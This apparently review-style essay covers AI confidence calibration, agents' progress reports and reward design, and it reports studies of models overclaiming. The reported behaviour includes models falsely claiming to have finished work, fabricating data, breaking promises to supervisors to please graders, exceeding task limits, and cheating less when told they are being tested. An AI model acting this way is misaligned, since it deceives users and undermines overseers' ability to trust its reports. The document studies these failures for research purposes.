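*FireWorldBench* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores partial credit and confidence separately. It tests models on questions about fires, most of them simulated. Some answers have several required parts, such as where smoke will spread and which area will become dangerous. A model gets partial credit for each correct part, but the benchmark scores its confidence against whether the entire answer is right. An answer with eight of nine parts right gets 0.89 in partial credit but counts as wrong for the Brier score, so a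 model that gave it 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.81.

This test used answers about fires, not progress reports, but the same scoring suits any task that must be fully finished. The chance of finishing everything can be much lower than the average share finished. If each of nine parts has an independent 95% chance of being right, the expected partial credit is 95%, but the chance that all nine are right is 63%.

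Models with similar partial credit can differ widely in the quality of their confidence. On simulated fires, Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 46.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 44.8%, but their Brier scores were 0.345 and 0.222. When Chen and colleagues trained four small models on fire data, partial credit rose by 7 to 12 points but all four Brier scores got worse, which a developer who looked only at partial credit would have missed.

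### Agents' estimates of their own progress

While a task is under way, confidence that it will be completed is a forecast, and the question has to specify how much budget is left. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) asks for the probability that an agent will complete its task within the remaining steps if it takes a given action next and then continues as before. It separately asks whether the action made a useful contribution, and specifies that later failure doesn't erase earlier progress. An agent can therefore get credit for useful work on a task it is unlikely to finish.

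In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on 100 difficult programming tasks. At three points in each run, they gave the record so far to a second agent built on the same model and asked it for the chance of success. After the run, another such agent estimated the chance that the finished repair was correct. The table shows the average estimates.

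| Model | Actual success | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the runs, which brought the average estimates for GPT and Gemini closer to the truth. But it fell almost equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five points. At the 75% point, GPT's estimates ranked a successful run above a failed one 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. A user couldn't have relied on the drop in confidence to decide which runs to stop. Gemini's ranking improved from 49% to 64%, but 100 tasks are too few to measure such changes precisely.

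The high estimates after the run came from reviewers that saw the finished repair but not the record of how the agent produced it. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the price of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount whether the repair was right or wrong, so rescaling the original estimates would have worked better and needed no extra compute.

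It is simpler to ask the agent which stage it has reached. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents solve simulated customers' phone problems and end every message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They found the correct label by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulated system and checking the system's state.

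GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave a correct label at least 90% of the time before acting and at least 87% of the time after finishing, but at most 12% of the time in between. Most of the errors partway through understated progress. Among the five models that did worst partway through, 82–90% of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest were premature reports of completion.

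The newer GPT-6 Astra made its errors at a different stage. It labelled every partly finished task correctly but only 48% of the completed ones, and its wrong labels again named an earlier stage. It may have withheld the "completed" label until the customer confirmed that the problem was solved. These figures ignore a formatting error. GPT-6 Astra put its labels inside a data structure that the scoring program couldn't read, so under the strict rules it scored zero at every stage. An evaluator should therefore score a report's format separately from its truth.

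Premature claims of completion were less common than understatement, but they matter more when software relies on them to decide whether to stop. In one run, the customer's connection had to reach 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and declared the task done, and the software ended the run. If the software had compared the measurement with the target, it would have kept the agent working.

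## What training teaches models to report

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, a grader gives every attempt a score called a reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. If the grader gives a false claim of completion a higher reward than an honest account of partial work, training will make false claims more common.

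### The best report under four rewards

Suppose an agent has to decide whether 40 files of payment code contain a fault. Its budget runs out after it has read 20 files and found no faults. In past reviews, when the first 20 files were clean, the whole set was clean 70% of the time. The agent's best answer is therefore "no fault", with 70% confidence. The table shows the average reward for three possible reports.

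| What the grader rewards | "I read 20 of 40 files. No fault, 70% sure." | "I read all 40 files. No fault, 100% sure." |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A correct answer, minus the Brier penalty | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| The share of files the report claims | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The share of files in the log, minus 0.25 for a false account | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A grader that checks only the answer gives all three reports the same reward. Adding the Brier penalty makes 70% the best confidence to state, but the agent can still claim to have read all 40 files without losing any reward. A grader that is given only the report and rewards apparent thoroughness gives the false claim twice as much reward. A grader with access to the log gives the honest account the highest reward but doesn't score confidence. Adding the log-based reward to the one with the Brier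 penalty scores both the account and the confidence, and the honest report then earns 0.99, against 0.74 and 0.65 for the others.

A grader without the log may still notice some false claims. If it detects them with probability d and scores them 0, falsely claiming to have read all 40 files scores 1 − d on average. An agent that has read 20 files would score 0.50 for an honest report, so the false claim scores higher on average unless d is at least 50%. If the agent has read 36 files, an honest report scores 0.90, and honesty is the better choice once d is above 10%. The incentive to overclaim is greatest when the agent has to stop early. A report that omits how many files were read would still score 1.00 from a grader that assumes full coverage, because it contains no false statement to detect.

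### Training on the answer and the confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with the joint score of correctness and confidence as a reward. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. It earned an extra reward for keeping to this format. It wrote 32 responses to each question.

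One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question normally takes facts from two of them. The researchers kept both of those paragraphs in a third of the questions, removed one in another third, and removed both in the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six datasets not used in training, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and everyday reasoning.

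| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Including confidence in the reward greatly improved calibration and had little effect on accuracy. The model rewarded only for correctness was almost always close to 100% confident, so its calibration error was about the same as its error rate. On HotpotQA, its calibration error was still lower than before training because it was right more often. On the other datasets, its accuracy barely changed but its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which is better evidence that rewarding only correctness makes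 a model more overconfident.

The model trained on correctness wasn't trained to state its confidence, so the second model, which was trained specifically to judge answers, is a fairer comparison. On the six other datasets, the model trained with the joint reward had only slightly lower calibration error than the judge. It ranked right answers above wrong ones 68% of the time, against 58% for the judge, and it did so with one model instead of two. But its calibration error of 0.21 is still large, so a user couldn't rely on its stated confidence on a new kind of task.

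The researchers repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. On three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was almost the same with the joint reward (72.7%) as with the reward that left out confidence (72.9%), but the calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. On five other datasets, the joint reward cut the error from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower. A variant was first trained on 500 examples with an analysis of uncertainty written by a larger model. It had the lowest calibration errors, but its accuracy on the other datasets fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

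The written analysis improved calibration less than the reward did. When the jointly trained model was told to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When the model trained on correctness was asked to write the same kind of analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A developer with a tight token budget could therefore drop the analysis and keep most of the improvement.

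*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) relates the joint reward to how much users gain by relying on a model's stated confidence. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t, gains 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong. Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, the user's gain is exactly half the joint reward. For example, a right answer stated at 70% has an average gain of 0.455 and a joint reward of 0.91. Like the Brier score, the joint reward gives every threshold equal weight.

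### Attempts to repeat the result

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* applied the same reward to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and reproduced the main result. Compared with training on correctness alone, the reward reduced average calibration error from 0.32 to 0.14 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.52 to 0.31 on eight others, with about the same accuracy.

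The model still gave most answers one of a few high confidence levels. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, so a user would get little warning that its answers to the harder problems were less likely to be right.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a failed attempt to calibrate Qwen3-14B by training it on trivia questions with a similar reward. In the longest run, of 437 steps, the model's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while its accuracy varied from 69% to 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so they concluded only that calibration did not emerge easily in their setting.

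A lack of variety in the model's confidence could explain both results. Reinforcement learning compares only responses that the model has written. If all 32 responses to a question state 92%, the comparison can't reveal that 60% would have earned more. Before training, the three models in *On the Pitfalls* stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Damani and colleagues' starting model was badly calibrated too, but their training questions with missing paragraphs may have given it more reason to express doubt.

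The researchers' proposed solution is to teach the model a wider range of confidences before reinforcement learning. They had the model answer each question 50 times, then set the target confidence for each response halfway between the success rate across all 50 and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, each right answer got a target of 70% and each wrong one a target of 20%, so the average target was still 40%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of responses for each target. With this added step, calibration error under the joint reward fell further, to 0.09 on the mathematics benchmarks and 0.18 on the others.

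*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward by also using the confidence a model reports during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the idea for models that reason about a distribution of possible answers. These methods reward a model for accurately estimating how likely its answer is to be right, but not for truthfully reporting how much of the work it did.

### The case that training causes overclaiming

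OpenAI's model o3 has made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI has attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 often left parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone and then claimed to have finished. In a small project to reproduce a research paper, it skipped substantial parts without saying so. Opus 4.6 did this less.

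Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. The parts the model skipped support this explanation, because they tended to be difficult and it was hard to see whether they had been done. A grader relying on the model's report would be least likely to notice a gap there. The model also tended to stop as it neared the limit on how much text it could hold. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised long runs or cut them off, making it safer to finish early.

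This account rests mostly on one researcher's experience using two models on tasks chosen to be long and hard to check. Greenblatt also doubts that the models have a single, deliberate aim of looking successful, and thinks they more likely learned a collection of habits that worked in training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes graders reward. They used checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, from early and late in a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. They wrote artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained copies of each checkpoint on them. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader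 rewarded and what the leadership wanted.

The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

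By the late checkpoint, the model mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, even when it believed the company's leadership wanted the opposite. Before it read any of the documents, it already broke the promise at about the 87% rate in the table. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, also showed a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

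Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless coding-style choices. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users, the company or the law, while its choices among those three changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the late checkpoint had simply become better at following documents.

The experiment is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on expected reward. It is weaker evidence about progress reports from released models, because the checkpoints had no safety training and the tests involved broken promises and falsified figures rather than unfinished work. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar behaviour in later models. Anthropic reports that internal monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled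 training runs, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unstated reasoning about graders increased during training.

OpenAI has also seen concealment in its own models. In September 2026 it disclosed six incidents, which *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) summarised as models hiding mistakes and making up data. In one, according to the Chinese news report *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为"* (李), a model couldn't find the historical data it needed, so it invented plausible data and didn't disclose this until someone asked directly. OpenAI said such behaviour usually appeared during training and that it was strengthening the penalties.

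### Whether the claim is only a habit

A model could also overclaim without taking graders into account. In most successful training runs, the model finishes the task and then reports that it has finished, so the reward reinforces both. If training contains few honest reports of unfinished work, the model may learn to end every run by saying the task is finished, whether or not it is. Training would still cause the overclaiming, but through a lack of honest examples rather than a reward for deception.

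The existing evidence is mixed on whether models report completion out of habit or because of a general drive to look successful. Greenblatt found that when asked whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically said at once that it hadn't. It could evidently recognise the gap, but it may have written its final report out of habit, without checking. However, habit doesn't explain why the model tended to skip the parts that were hardest to check. Wang, Wang and Wu found that most errors in agents' progress labels understated progress, which a general drive to look successful would not produce.

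An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by training three copies of one model on the same kind of review and logging the files each copy reads.

| Copy | Training runs | What the grader sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | All have enough budget to finish, and only finished reviews count | The log |
| B | Half are stopped halfway | Only the report |
| C | Half are stopped halfway | The log and the report |

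The experimenter would then stop all three copies, and the original model, halfway through new tasks and compare their reports with the logs. Copy A was never rewarded for falsely claiming completion, so if it overclaims more than the original model, habit is the likely cause. If copy B overclaims much more than copy A, rewarding false claims adds to the problem. Copy C would show whether inspecting the log prevents overclaiming.

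Even a high rate of overclaiming in copy B might be a habit that false rewards had strengthened. The experimenter could test this with Højmark and colleagues' method, by training copy B on documents which state that graders now reward admitting unfinished work. Overclaiming should fall if the copy adjusts its reports to what it believes about graders, and change much less if overclaiming is a fixed habit. The control would be the same number of documents about honest reporting that attribute the preference to someone other than the grader.

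### Remedies in training

One remedy is to include impossible tasks in training and reward the model for admitting that it can't do them. The developer knows that any claim of success on these tasks is false, so the grader doesn't have to inspect the work. Suppose an admission earns 1 on an impossible task and 0 on a possible one, and a claim of success earns the reverse. The model then does best by admitting failure when it thinks the task is probably impossible. Too many impossible tasks, or too large a reward for admitting failure, would teach it to give up on difficult but possible ones.

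This remedy may not carry over to work that the model could have finished. An agent that has read only 20 of 40 files would have to admit that it didn't finish, which is different from admitting that it couldn't. If the grader sees only the report, the agent still gets a higher score by claiming to have read all 40.

OpenAI used impossible tasks in this way before it released the GPT-5.6 models. Yet in OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 205 of 219 incomplete reviews, or 93.6%, compared with 75.1% for the other nine models together. Their training as a whole therefore did not make them report unfinished reviews honestly, though the remedy may still have had an effect. The benchmark didn't include a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without the remedy, and such a copy might have given misleading reports even more often or left more reviews incomplete. The reviews were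 also possible to complete, so they didn't test the situation that the remedy addresses most directly.

A second remedy is to ask for a separate account after the main report and reward it only for being true. Suppose the main report earns 1.00 for claiming all 40 files or 0.50 for admitting to only 20, and a true account afterwards earns another 0.50. The agent does best by overclaiming in the report and then admitting it, for a total of 1.50. The developer learns the truth, but a user who sees only the main report does not. The developer also must not use the admission to lower the first reward. If admitting the gap cut that reward to 0.50, the agent would have no incentive to admit it, because the total would be 1.00 either way.

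A grader that can inspect the record can check the main report directly, but it has to rely on the record more than on the report. Greenblatt found that write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that an agent had achieved something when it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewers were told to look for that exact problem. A grader could avoid some of this by working out from the record what the agent did before reading the report.

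Training can also teach a model to exploit the grader's errors. Yang and colleagues' automated checker missed 13% of unfaithful claims. Training with such a checker would reward the claims it misses, so these may become more common and the detection rate may fall. Developers should therefore measure overclaiming with a checker or human reviewers that had no part in the training.

### Cheating rates and honest reports in newer models

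News reports in December 2026 said that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than rival models, based on figures from the Frontier Hazard Tracker of Gray Swan, an AI security company. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

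These rates measure how agents act, so a low rate doesn't establish that an agent would admit to leaving a task half done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in which an agent could take a shortcut that fools the scoring system. The kinds of cheating it lists are all improper actions and don't include giving a false account of the work. In one scenario, an agent deleted a file that another team was using and finished without reporting it, but the deletion would have been misconduct even if the agent had reported it.

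In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured models' conduct separately from their self-reports. It gave five models cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits and used another language model to identify runs in which they tried to exceed those limits. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, puts the share of such runs at 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, with 475 runs per model. The rate did not steadily rise or fall across the three GPT generations.

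AISI then asked the models about their behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. This is more careful than the press coverage, which said that most models would not admit to cheating. Some models acknowledged the action but called it permitted, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. Such a model has given an honest account of its actions, even if its judgement is poor. An evaluator should therefore score whether a model discloses the action separately from whether it agrees that the action was wrong. The cheating rates also imply only about 37 to 67 cheating runs per model, so small differences between models' self-reports would mean little.

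A model can cheat less without describing its work more accurately. In a preliminary test, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Some of the runs that the graders had marked as cheating looked like false alarms at first, because Fable 5.2 described its solutions as if they were legitimate. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and the difference affected what the solution did. Fable 5.2 seemed to overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5.

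The same test gives a reason to be cautious about low cheating rates. In one scenario, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line only reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. The test was a few days' work on a small number of scenarios, but the result resembles Højmark and colleagues' finding that a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes is being graded. An evaluator comparing generations should run both models with and without such a line, and compare their reports with the logs in each case.
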